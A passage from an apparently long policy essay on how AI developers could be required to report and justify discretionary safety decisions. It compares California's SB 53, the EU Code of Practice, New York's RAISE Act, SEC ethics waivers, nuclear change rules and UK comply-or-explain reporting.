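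Whether a lapse breaks the law can therefore depend on which document contains the commitment. Suppose Anthropic switches off a monitoring system for a month. If the compliance framework commits the company to running that system, it has violated the framework and could face a penalty. If only a Risk Report describes the system, then under its voluntary policy, the company should report a noteworthy deviation, but the lapse would not by itself breach the compliance framework. The statutory duty to justify changes also applies to the compliance framework. Anthropic published its reasons for dropping its pause commitment from the voluntary policy in February 2026, but under its own division of the documents, SB 53 did not require it to.

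The separation is incomplete, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything material that a developer says about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, in any document. If Anthropic claimed in a Risk Report that the monitoring system had run all month, the Attorney General could challenge the claim without showing that the compliance framework mentioned the system. One could also argue that a voluntary policy can be a framework whatever its label, because SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Anthropic would presumably reply that the law lets it choose which document it publishes for compliance.

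It is reasonable to keep two documents, because fines encourage vague wording, while a voluntary policy can stay ambitious enough to give employees useful goals. But readers may mistake a company's voluntary promises for legally binding ones. When Anthropic welcomed SB 53, it said the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning transparency practices. That is true of publishing a framework or summarising risk assessments, but not of every safety promise in a separate policy.

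### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives providers one way to meet these obligations. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter and reports that Meta declined to sign.

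Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, a signatory must divide each main risk into measurable tiers. It sets these tiers itself, usually based on what a model can do. It must explain in its framework how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and failures of its safeguards. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

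It then defends that conclusion in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it prepares for the European AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The section on "reasons for proceeding" has to contain:

- a detailed justification for why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- a description of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside bodies had any input and how independent evaluators' findings informed the decision.

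The requirement to name the conditions under which an argument would fail is the most unusual of these, because it makes developers commit to something specific in advance. For example, a developer might argue that the risk of biological misuse is acceptable because its filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, and add that the argument would fail if someone found a prompt that reliably got past them. If a researcher publishes such a prompt three months later, the developer can't easily claim that it makes no difference. The Code gives this as a ground for updating the report, and the developer must repeat its risk assessment.

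A developer could try to avoid updates by naming only unlikely conditions, but under the Code other events can also require an update. These include a material change in the model's capabilities or use, a serious incident or near miss, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the original assessment. For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. Each update includes a log of what changed and why.

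The Code is less exact about who made the decision. It calls for an explanation of how the company decided but does not expressly require the company to name the people responsible or describe internal disagreement. A signatory must, however, describe in its framework how it divides responsibility for risk. One way to satisfy the Code is to assign the monitoring of risk management to an executive who does not also run research or product development. If the leadership overruled that executive, a full description of the decision should include that fact, although a company might read the requirement more narrowly.

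The Model Report also contains much of the evidence that an informed reader would need to challenge the reasoning. The developer must describe how it ran and scored its tests, explain the limitations of its safeguards, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. The developer must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, or justify not having used outside evaluators.

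This makes it harder to hide an interpretation than under SB 53. If a developer reads an unclear tier narrowly and so places its model below that tier, it will normally have to rely on that reading when it justifies the risk. It could still gloss over the reading, but the regulator can ask for the underlying evidence.

Signatories must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still submit, without delay, an interim report that includes its reasons for proceeding. The public gets at most a summary, which signatories publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

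The Code also comes closer than SB 53 to a duty to explain deviations. A signatory must assess its framework and its compliance at least once a year, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think either has been seriously undermined. It must record "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the last assessment and make a plan if the problem could recur. The Code does not expressly require signatories to send this assessment to the AI Office, but they must keep track of their key risk decisions so that they can show the Office on request that they followed the Code.

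One gap concerns models that a company has not released. Signatories to the Code are expected to assess risk throughout development, but they have to submit a Model Report only when they put a model on the market. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before reporting on it. California's quarterly summaries cover this period, but they contain less reasoning than a Model Report.

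The AI Office is a forum in Bovens's sense. According to Kodama and Chen, the Commission's enforcement starts in August 2026. The Code sets no fines, but Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that breaches its obligations up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the limit would be €300 million. How well the Office uses these powers will depend partly on its staff. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people and said many more specialists were needed.

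### Why the Code resembles comply or explain

Meta can decline to sign the Code, but it must still comply with the AI Act. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission's guidelines suggest that such a provider compare its measures with the Code's in a gap analysis. They also warn, in the passage that Kodama and Chen quote, that the provider may face more requests for information and access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider complies.

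The choice therefore resembles "comply or explain". The main difference is that a provider must satisfy a regulator, not just its shareholders, that its alternative meets the law.

The Code includes a smaller version of the same approach. It lists specific security measures, but a signatory can depart from many of them if, for example, they do not fit its digital infrastructure. The signatory must then adopt other measures and justify in its Model Report how they achieve the same objectives. Because outsiders wrote both the measures and the objectives, a developer cannot reduce what it has to explain by writing a vaguer list, as it still can with its risk tiers.

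### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought it close to California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of SB 53's wording, including the requirement to justify material modifications within 30 days and the good-faith exception, so it starts with the same gap for interpretations.

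New York's requirements for the framework are somewhat stronger than California's. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while SB 53 asks how it "approaches" them. A developer that takes this seriously will leave itself fewer unclear clauses to interpret. New York also requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. As in California, a large developer submits confidential summaries of its internal-use assessments every three months, but New York must agree to any different schedule.

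The most important difference is that New York will have an office, within its Department of Financial Services, that can make rules. The office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would promote safety and transparency. For instance, it might require developers to report when they adopt a new interpretation of a threshold, and the legislature would not have to amend the law first. Large developers will pay for the office's work and must file a statement of their ownership and contacts, so the office will know whom to question. The office still might not ask about discretionary decisions.

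Under New York's RAISE Act, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The limits were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which adds a requirement for outside audits.

| Instrument | Trigger | Required reasons | Recipient | Timing | Maximum sanction |
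|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, framework changes | Material modification of the framework | A justification, with no set content | The public | Within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, transparency report | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Summaries of assessments, results and steps taken; no express duty to say why the risk is acceptable | The public | Before or at deployment | $1 million per violation |
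| SB 53, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary of the assessment | California Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | $1 million per violation |
| EU Code, Model Report | Placing a model on the market; later events that undermine the justification | Why the risks are acceptable, when the reasoning would fail, and how the company decided | AI Office; the public may get a summary | By market release, with a possible delay of 15 business days for the full report; regular updates | None in the Code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
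| EU Code, framework assessment | Twelve months passing, or grounds to doubt the framework or adherence to it | Reasons for any non-adherence | No express duty to submit; the AI Office can request records of key decisions | At least yearly | As for the Model Report |
| AI Act, outside the Code | Not following an approved code or harmonised standard | How other measures meet the Act's obligations, for example through a gap analysis | European Commission | Requests possible throughout the model's life | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
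| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in SB 53; the new office may add others | As in SB 53, with a framework "in detail" | The public; the new office for internal-use summaries | As in SB 53, but the office must agree to any other internal-use schedule | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

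## Deciding which decisions must be reported

A developer can deviate from a text only if the text is specific enough to violate. For this reason, the California and New York laws handle changes of interpretation badly, as does any other duty to report deviations.

Suppose two invented developers, Alder and Birch, use the same filter to block requests for help with biological weapons. Testers attack each company's filter 200 times and get past it 14 times, a success rate of 7%. Alder's framework allows release only if under 5% of attacks succeed, while Birch's requires "adequate" safeguards. Both companies release their models. Alder has deviated from its framework and must explain itself. Birch's safety officer has decided that 7% is adequate, so Birch has followed its framework and has nothing to report. The two models are equally risky, but the public hears only about Alder's because Alder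 made the more useful promise.

Alder could also avoid reporting a deviation. It could raise its limit to 10% before the release. It would have to disclose that amendment once, and every later result between 5% and 10% would comply. Or it could keep the limit and reconsider what counts as a successful attack. If it decides that five of the 14 answers were too incomplete to help anyone, nine successes remain, or 4.5%. That might be a sensible judgement, since a filter works if it lets through only useless fragments. But outsiders would want to see the reasons for it, and a duty to report deviations would not require Alder to give them.

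There are three main designs for the trigger:

- With an **outside-code trigger**, a developer reports when it departs from a code that someone else wrote.
- With a **waiver trigger**, it reports when it sets aside a provision of its own code.
- With a **listed-decision trigger**, it reports every decision of certain types, whether or not the decision departs from anything.

### Departures from an outside code

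The UK Corporate Governance Code and the security measures in the EU's AI code require companies to report when they depart from a standard set by an outside body. If an outside body set the 5% limit, both companies would have to explain the 7%, and Birch could not avoid a report by writing "adequate" in its own framework.

Choosing the limit and the test is difficult. A success rate means little unless the code also specifies how skilled the attackers are and how long they get. If the code's drafters are as unsure about this as the developers, they may write "adequate" themselves, leaving the same problem. The EU code's drafters avoided part of this difficulty by letting each signatory set its own risk tiers.

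An imperfect number does less damage in a comply-or-explain code than in a binding rule, because a developer can depart from the code if it has a good reason. The code's drafters can therefore be more specific than a legislature could. They still need to know enough to choose a sensible starting point, and they may not for some risks, such as models that act against their developers' wishes.

### Waivers of a company's own code

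The best evidence on making waivers trigger a report comes from American company law. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, its board let the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, own entities that Enron used to move assets and liabilities off its books. Congress responded in section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 by requiring disclosure rather than banning such arrangements. Public companies had to disclose whether they had a code of ethics for their senior financial officers, explain why if they had none, and immediately disclose any change to the code or waiver of it.

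The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote the detailed rules in 2003 and extended them to chief executives. It let each company choose the specific provisions of its code because it thought codes should vary. It defined a waiver as the company's approval of a "material departure" from the code, and an "implicit waiver" as the company's failure to act within a reasonable time on a material departure that an executive officer knows about.

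A company can disclose a waiver under what is now Item 5.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing significant events to investors. The 2003 rules gave it five business days to do so. It can use its website instead if it has announced this choice in its annual report. Either way, it must state the nature of the waiver, its date and who received it, but it does not have to explain why it granted the waiver.

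The SEC's concept of an implicit waiver would be useful in AI. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to log all internal use of a new model, and the logging breaks in March. An engineer tells an executive, who leaves it broken until June. Nobody approved a departure from the framework, so a rule that required reporting only approved departures would miss the lapse. Under the SEC's definition, the company has waived its commitment by failing to act. But the definition covers only lapses that an executive knows about, so a lapse known only to engineers would never have to be reported.

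Companies have disclosed very few waivers. In *Placebo Ethics* (2010), the law professors Rodrigues and Stegemoller examined 200 randomly selected firms and found one disclosed waiver in five years. To check whether there should have been more, they looked at the transactions with insiders that a separate rule requires companies to report. In 33 instances, a company appeared to have broken the waiver rule. In another 70, the company had avoided the rule because its code was too weak to forbid conflicts of interest like those at Enron.

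They also counted the waivers that all public companies filed with the SEC in the six years after the law passed, and found only 36. The true number of disclosures is higher, because companies generally posted their waivers online, according to Compliance Week's *Ethics waivers rare, most posted on corporate web sites*. The market generally did not react to the 36 filings, which suggests that the waivers were for harmless matters.

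The content of the filings fits that reading. An earlier article, *From Loyalty to Conflict* (Rodrigues, 2009), found four waivers among the filings from the first half of 2007. One allowed a chief executive to donate shares to charity during a period when company policy barred insiders from trading. Another covered managers' occasional use of a private plane that officers and stockholders partly owned. Rodrigues considered all four routine. The rule may have discouraged boards from granting worse waivers, but she thought it just as likely that boards granted them without disclosing them.

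Rodrigues also explains why requiring companies to disclose waivers can reward a weak code. A company might want a strict code with occasional exceptions, but if each exception becomes public, the company can avoid embarrassment by softening the code so that it never needs one. A legal training publication advised that "the less frequently" a company needs to grant waivers, "the better", though it warned against drafting a code solely for that purpose.

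It is less clear that companies followed this advice. The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne had predicted that they would rewrite their codes, and in Truth on the Market's *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers Under SOX* (2010) he was pleased to see so many weak ones. But he conceded that the study could not confirm his prediction, because the codes might have been weak before the law. Rodrigues cites another researcher, Joshua Newberg, who found that companies changed their codes only modestly in response. The cause matters less for an AI reporting duty, because many AI frameworks are already loose and a waiver trigger would miss a lot even if no developer weakened its framework to avoid reporting.

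### When approval is not a waiver

A code can also look strict and still produce no waivers. Langevoort (2010), in *Placebo Statutes?*, a reply to the study, objects that a sound code need only forbid transactions between a company and its executives that are unfair or undisclosed. Under a typical code, an executive reports the conflict and disinterested directors decide whether the transaction is fair. If they approve it, they have arguably followed the code rather than waived it.

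The SEC's definition left open whether a company that finds no violation can still be granting a waiver. A committee of the American Bar Association had written to the SEC that a company does not grant a waiver when it finds no violation through "factual investigation or code interpretation". The SEC adopted its rule without accepting or rejecting this view. Langevoort suspects that securities lawyers quickly took up the committee's reading, and he knew of no prominent case that challenged it. He blames Congress, which drafted the law badly, more than the lawyers. He thinks most lawyers feel no moral obligation to fill gaps in a rule when Congress or an agency has not stated the duty clearly.

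Many AI frameworks also let developers avoid needing a waiver. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can overrule the Safety Advisory Group without one because the framework gives them the final decision. Alder could likewise say that it had only interpreted its code when it stopped counting five of the 14 successful attacks.

A company can disclose a doubtful case without conceding that it is a waiver. According to the legal publisher CCH (2011), the company Nautilus granted its chief executive a waiver in September 2010 because he had an interest in the buyers of notes it was selling, but only "to the extent that" this might be a conflict of interest under its code. An AI developer could report a contested reading of a threshold in the same way. But a waiver rule gives a lawyer who thinks the reading is correct no reason to recommend reporting it.

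### Reporting every decision of a listed type

Rodrigues and Stegemoller proposed scrapping the waiver rule and requiring companies to disclose immediately any related-party transaction involving their chief executive, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer, whatever the companies' own codes allowed. This is a listed-decision trigger, and their study is some evidence for it, because they could look for missing waivers only by using a rule that already required companies to report certain types of transaction.

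American nuclear regulation has a more developed version. To get a licence, a reactor's operator submits a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the analyses showing that its safety equipment will work. A plant needs many changes over its life, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not want to approve each one. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, lets the operator make some of them without asking the NRC (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, as of July 2026).

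The operator first screens the modification. The regulation counts it as a "change" only if it affects what a part of the plant is designed to do, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Replacing an emergency cooling pump with one that takes two seconds longer to reach full speed would count because it affects the pump's function, while repainting the pump room presumably would not.

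The operator then tests the change against eight criteria. It needs a licence amendment from the NRC before going ahead if the change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety report has analysed, or in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction;
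- create the possibility of a different type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of evaluation that the safety report used.

The operator also needs an amendment if the change affects the technical specifications in its licence. If none of this applies, it can install the slower pump. It must write down why it concluded that no amendment was necessary and keep that record for as long as it holds the licence, or for five years if the change is to procedures. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of each change with a summary of the evaluation. In a statement on the paperwork involved, the NRC said this report is usually a few pages long and helps staff check that the changes did not need approval.

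The operator therefore has to give reasons even when it believes it has stayed within the rules. Under a waiver trigger, an operator that believed this would not have to give any. If Birch had a similar duty, it would have to record why it considered a 7% success rate adequate, and someone could later disagree.

The criterion about methods would also apply to Alder's recount. Without permission, an operator may change part of its method only if the results stay essentially the same or become more conservative, and it may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the purpose. Alder's new way of counting turns a failure into a pass, so an equivalent rule would require Alder to get permission first, which is stricter than requiring it to explain afterwards.

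This approach still relies on details settled in advance. The NRC set the eight criteria, and the operator applies them to a detailed description of the plant that the NRC already has. The operator has discretion over the change because the regulation is fairly definite about which changes the operator can make alone.

Even then, the wording has needed work. In 1999, NRC staff proposed a full revision to make clearer when operators must evaluate a change and when they need approval (Travers, 1999, *Plans for Final Rule*). The rule is still under discussion, and a 2026 proposal would let operators use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is minimal (American Nuclear Society, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*). It would also let them change some methods without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for validating the new ones.

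AI developers could not copy the criteria unchanged. A plant operator can replace one pump and leave the rest of the plant as it was, while a new model can differ from the last one in almost everything it can do. Developers also lack agreed methods for calculating how often an AI accident would happen, so judging whether a change causes "more than a minimal increase" would be mostly guesswork. A list of reportable AI decisions would work better if it named events that leave a trace, such as a signed release decision or a written recommendation, instead of relying on calculated risk.

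### Applying the triggers to AI safety decisions

The table applies the three designs to the five kinds of discretionary decision in AI safety.

| Decision | Outside-code trigger | Waiver trigger | Listed-decision trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not applying a threshold | Report if the code defines the threshold and the model meets it | Report only if the developer accepts that its own threshold applied | Report each time the developer concludes that a tested model is below a threshold |
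| Judging a safeguard sufficient | Report if the safeguard misses the code's standard | Report if it misses a definite standard in the framework; none if the standard is "adequate" | Report each time the developer relies on a safeguard to justify a release |
| Interpreting an unclear clause | Report only if the new reading departs from the code | Usually none | Report each new reading that changes the outcome of a decision |
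| Overriding advisers | Report if the code requires the leadership to follow them | None if the framework gives the leadership the final word | Report each decision against a formal recommendation |
| Relaxing a requirement because of competitors | Report if the result falls below the code | None if the framework allows it | Report each use of competitors' conduct as a reason |

Interpretations are the hardest to list. Staff interpret a framework every time they use it, so a duty to report every interpretation would be unworkable. Under the version in the table, a developer must report an interpretation if the previous reading would have led to a different decision. Alder's recount meets that test because the model fails under the old count and passes under the new one. A first interpretation has no previous reading to compare it with, so the list could also require a report whenever the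 developer's own experts disagree in writing about what a clause means.

Cases where the leadership overrides its advisers are easier to identify, because the decision contradicts a recommendation. But the leadership may learn to ask for advice informally, or to wait until the advisers have softened their view. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring a written recommendation before each major release.

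California's transparency reports and the EU's Model Reports already use a simple listed trigger, the release of a model. Outsiders can see a release, so this trigger is hard to dispute. But one release can involve dozens of discretionary decisions, and the developer may describe only the final one. Other important decisions involve no release, such as letting staff use an unfinished model or dropping a category of risk from a framework.

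xAI's removal of the draft thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded is a good test. A waiver trigger would miss it because a draft binds nobody. A list would catch it only if someone had thought to include the removal of a published threshold, drafts included. Any list will have omissions like this at first, so some body needs the power to add to it, as New York's new office may have. A waiver trigger, including implicit waivers, could also run alongside the list and catch clear departures that its authors did not foresee.

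### Leaving out trivial decisions

Nearly every reporting rule filters out small matters. The SEC asks about "material" departures, the NRC allows "minimal" increases, and Anthropic promises to report "noteworthy" deviations.

Without a filter, important reports can get lost among routine ones. In the first half of 2007, according to Rodrigues, companies used Form 8-K to disclose 56 amendments to ethics codes and 42 new codes, so the four waivers were about 4% of the total. *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures*, by Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues, examined all 2,121 filings under Item 5.05 from 2004 to 2020 and found that updates and clarifications had become the main type. Investors did not ignore the filings altogether. Trading volume and volatility reacted significantly, though share prices did not, which may mean that investors disagreed about what the disclosures meant.

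The cost of writing reports is probably a smaller problem. The SEC estimated that one filing about a change or waiver would take five hours. At that rate, an AI developer that adjusted its safeguards 1,000 times a year would spend 5,000 hours explaining the adjustments, which is the work of two to three full-time employees. A large developer can afford that, or several times as much for more technical explanations. But few outsiders would read 1,000 reports, and engineers might put off a useful repair to avoid the paperwork.

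Filters are a problem because the company itself usually decides what passes them. Langevoort describes a later SEC rule that required companies to promptly disclose contracts with their own insiders, much like a rule that lists which decisions must be reported. It covered only material contracts, and he notes that this limit made it hard to test whether companies complied. A list can therefore lose much of its advantage if each item covers only "material" decisions.

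A numerical threshold makes it easier to check whether a decision should have been reported. Rodrigues and Stegemoller looked for missing waivers using a rule that covered transactions above $120,000, as Rodrigues described it in 2009. An AI rule could require a report whenever monitoring stops for more than 24 hours. But a one-hour gap in monitoring during a powerful model's first internal use could matter more than a two-day gap on an old model, so the rule would need different limits for different situations.

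Under the nuclear approach, the operator records its reasoning for every change that passes the initial screening, and the NRC gets a short summary of each. An AI developer could similarly log every listed decision in a line or two and write a full explanation only for the larger ones. The reporting filter would then matter less, because it would determine only how much the developer writes, and a reviewer could look through the short entries for decisions that deserved more. Reviewers would still need another way to find decisions that the developer never logged. Changes that clearly strengthen a safeguard could stay in the short log, although some changes strengthen a safeguard in one respect and weaken it in another. For example, a new content filter may block more requests in English but fewer in other languages.

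Small changes can also add up. Suppose six updates to a filter each raise the success rate of attacks by half a percentage point, taking it from 4% to 7%. A developer could fairly call each update immaterial. The nuclear regulation does not clearly prevent this, because the operator compares each new change with a safety report that already includes the earlier ones. An AI rule could require the developer to compare each update with the last full explanation it published. If the rule allowed a rise of one percentage point without a report, the developer would have to report the third update, which would bring the success rate to 5.5%.

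## What makes an explanation informative

A trigger makes a developer write something, but the developer could meet many of the duties described so far by writing that it had considered the matter carefully and was satisfied. Listed companies in Britain have had the same freedom under "comply or explain" since the 1990s, and researchers have graded more than a thousand of their explanations. These explanations are good evidence of what organisations write when they must give reasons but can choose the reasons themselves.

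### What the UK Code requires

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a British regulator, maintains the UK Corporate Governance Code. The current version, from 2024, applies to financial years that began on or after 1 January 2025, except for one provision on internal controls that took effect a year later. The Code's principles are broad, and a company must apply all of them and report how it did so. Its provisions are more specific. For example, a chair should be independent when appointed and should leave after nine years, and someone from outside should help review the board's performance at least every three years.

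A company may depart from a provision, but the UK Listing Rules then require it to disclose the departure and give its reasons, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026) explains. The company does not need anyone's approval, but dissatisfied shareholders can complain, vote against directors or sell their shares. Accounting researchers Shrives and Brennan, who developed a way to grade explanations on seven characteristics, point out that no regulation governs what an explanation must contain.

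The FRC does give advice. According to the FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026), a good explanation should:

- name the provision and describe the circumstances;
- give a convincing rationale for the alternative that the company chose;
- consider the risks of that alternative and describe what the company is doing about them;
- state whether the departure is temporary and, if so, when it will end;
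- be understandable and persuasive.

Companies decide how much attention each item needs. The FRC considers an explained departure from a provision better evidence of good governance than box-ticking, especially where the provision does not suit the company.

Many explanations fall well short of this. The FRC quotes one company that kept a chair who had not been independent when appointed. The company's explanation was that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". In the FRC's view, a useful explanation would cover why a new chair might not bring the same or better skills, what the risks were, and how the board was planning for a successor.

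### No reason, a stock phrase, or a reason nobody can test

In *Corporate Governance in the UK*, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005) measured how common such explanations were. They studied 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London, from December 1998 to June 2004. They used annual reports to check whether companies complied with eight provisions of an earlier version of the Code, such as having different people as chair and chief executive and limiting directors' contracts to a year. They collected 10,288 observations, each covering one company, one provision and one year. Companies complied in 8,712 of them, which left 1,576 departures to explain.

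The researchers sorted the departures by whether they had no explanation, a general one or a specific one. An explanation counted as specific only if it contained verifiable details about the company's own circumstances. They did not assess whether the reasons made business sense, so their count of good explanations is generous.

Companies gave no reason for 17% of departures, which broke even the letter of the Code, and most of the reasons they did give were general. For a typical provision, about 90 in every 100 observations showed compliance. Of the ten departures, two had no explanation, six had an unconvincing one, and two had a specific one. The journal version of *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) also reports frequent use of standard explanations.

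A stock phrase is easy to recognise because any company could use it in any year. In 1999 Reuters explained that it had not named a senior independent director because "it considers such an appointment to be unnecessary at present". In 1998 Rentokil Initial defended contracts longer than a year as "in the best interests of the company". Both companies said only that they thought their decision was right, without saying why. But BBA explained in 1998 that it had not yet appointed a senior independent director because three new non-executives had joined in the past 12 months and needed time to settle in. A shareholder could check those appointments and, if the post was still empty a year or two later, ask why.

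An explanation can be detailed and still be impossible to test. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) presents one such explanation as a good example. A company's externally assisted board review was due in 2021. Each year its nomination committee decided that, with so many changes to the board, an outside review would be "of limited benefit given the circumstances". The company ran internal reviews with a third-party survey instead, and promised to decide on the method for 2025 by "taking all relevant factors at the time into account".

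This is much better than a stock phrase because readers learn how long the review has been overdue and what replaced it. But the same reason could justify another delay for as long as directors keep joining and leaving. The company does not specify how stable the board must be before an outside review becomes useful, and a changing board might need one more than a stable board does. Readers can verify the facts but can't test whether they support the decision.

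AI developers could easily produce explanations of this kind. A developer might report that it ran 40 evaluations, consulted six experts and concluded "on balance" that a model fell below a threshold. Even if every number were accurate, a reader would not know what result would have led to the opposite conclusion.

### Whether a good explanation makes a difference

Some companies do seem to depart from the Code for good reasons. Arcot and colleagues found that shares in companies that complied fully or gave specific explanations returned 5% a year more than shares in companies that departed with general explanations or none. After they adjusted for company size and the ratio of book value to market value, the gap exceeded 12%. Companies that departed with specific reasons had returns similar to those of companies that complied.

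The researchers infer that poor explanations can help identify poorly governed companies, and that investors had not noticed this, because otherwise share prices would already have reflected the difference. The 12% figure calls for caution because the researchers did not control for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising, and they thought its effect was likely to be significant. The returns are also not evidence that writing a better explanation improves a company, since well-run companies may just write better ones. If so, giving every company a good template could make explanations look better while making them less useful for identifying well-run companies.

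Investors seem to have paid more attention to results. In *Comply or Explain*, MacNeil and Li (2006) studied FTSE 100 companies that repeatedly departed from the Code and found an apparent link between a company's share price performance and its investors' tolerance of the departures. Checking a share price is easier than working out whether an unusual board structure is better than the one in the Code.

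The supermarket chain Morrisons shows how this can go wrong. Arcot and colleagues report that it departed from six of the eight provisions they studied and gave poor explanations or none. They also report that it had no non-executive directors. Shareholders apparently did not object while the company performed well. In 2004 it took over a rival, Safeway, and issued the first profit warning in its history, followed by three more. Shareholders then pressured the company, and it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005. By July its shares had fallen nearly 40% behind the FTSE 100.

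A lack of accidents can be poor evidence of safety. A filter that lets through 7% of dangerous requests may cause no harm for two years because nobody capable of using the answers has tried to get them. If outsiders judge AI developers by their public accidents, a developer that has had none will be able to give weak reasons for its decisions without being challenged.

Comply or explain has succeeded mainly in getting companies to comply. Average compliance per provision in Arcot and colleagues' sample rose from 76.7% to 91.4%. The share of companies that limited directors' contracts to a year rose from 35% to 80%, and the share with a senior independent director rose from 57% to 92%. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) credits the Code with making fully independent audit committees normal in Britain well before EU law required even one independent member.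 Other pressures, including the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, may have contributed. But companies that departed from the Code rarely improved their explanations. Most repeated the same one until they switched to full compliance. The average explanation improved after 2001 largely because companies with poor explanations started complying sooner than the others.

AI developers that write their own frameworks can't benefit in the same way. A company tired of defending its unusual board could adopt the structure in the Code. Birch, whose framework requires only "adequate" safeguards, has no outside standard to adopt, so its explanations would have to be useful in themselves.

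### Attempts to get better explanations

Regulators have long known about the problem. In its 2012 paper, the FRC recalled that a 2009 study for the European Commission had raised doubts about the quality of explanations and how closely anyone monitored them. The FRC informally examined about 60 British annual reports and accepted that the criticism had some merit. Hinks (2015) reported in *More scrutiny on the way for ‘comply or explain’* that the FRC planned to scrutinise explanations more closely that year. The FRC's chairman nonetheless defended the system, arguing that flexibility allowed more demanding standards than hard rules could. By then, 94% of companies complied with all of the Code's provisions or all but one or two.

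High compliance was also becoming a concern. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021) followed a review that found companies still preferred tick-box compliance to good reporting. The FRC later found that several companies claiming full compliance had clearly departed from at least one provision. In March 2026, the FRC (2026) issued new guidance urging investors, and the proxy advisers who recommend how they should vote, not to treat a well-reasoned departure as a failure. Board Agenda's *UK watchdog highlights governance code flexibility* (2026) reports that the FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, pointed to Marks & Spencer and British American Tobacco, which had offered their chairs terms beyond nine years, as examples of boards using their flexibility.

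It is hard to tell how much this effort has achieved. The FRC (2025) reported that explanations were becoming clearer and more specific to each company. A year later, according to a law firm's summary of the latest annual review (Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update*, 2026), it again thought their quality could improve. Nearly all companies that reported a departure now named the provision involved, a modest but real improvement. But the FRC advises every company at once and judges the results itself, so its reviews can't show what would have happened without the advice.

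The number of departures is also a poor measure of quality. The FRC's annual reviews counted 73 companies with at least one departure in 2022, 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The 2026 review found 39 in a random sample of 100. The number fell between 2022 and 2025 partly because companies brought executives' pensions into line with those of other staff, as a provision recommended. A fall can reflect better conduct, but it can also mean that companies conceal departures or give up arrangements that suited them.

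In *Thirty Years and Done* (2022), the company law scholars Cheffins and Reddy propose abolishing both the Code and comply or explain. They argue that much of the Code is now irrelevant and that expectations about disclosure and compliance have risen. MacNeil and Li had already concluded that people overstated the benefits of flexibility and that the Code could become part of ordinary company law.

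Arcot and colleagues suggest the less drastic remedy of keeping flexibility only where companies use it well. For each provision, they divided the number of specific explanations by the number of departures with no explanation. A low ratio suggests that companies mostly depart from the provision without a real reason. The ratio was below one for three provisions, two of which concerned the number and independence of non-executive directors. At least 95% of companies already complied with both of these, so the researchers thought little would be lost by making them compulsory.

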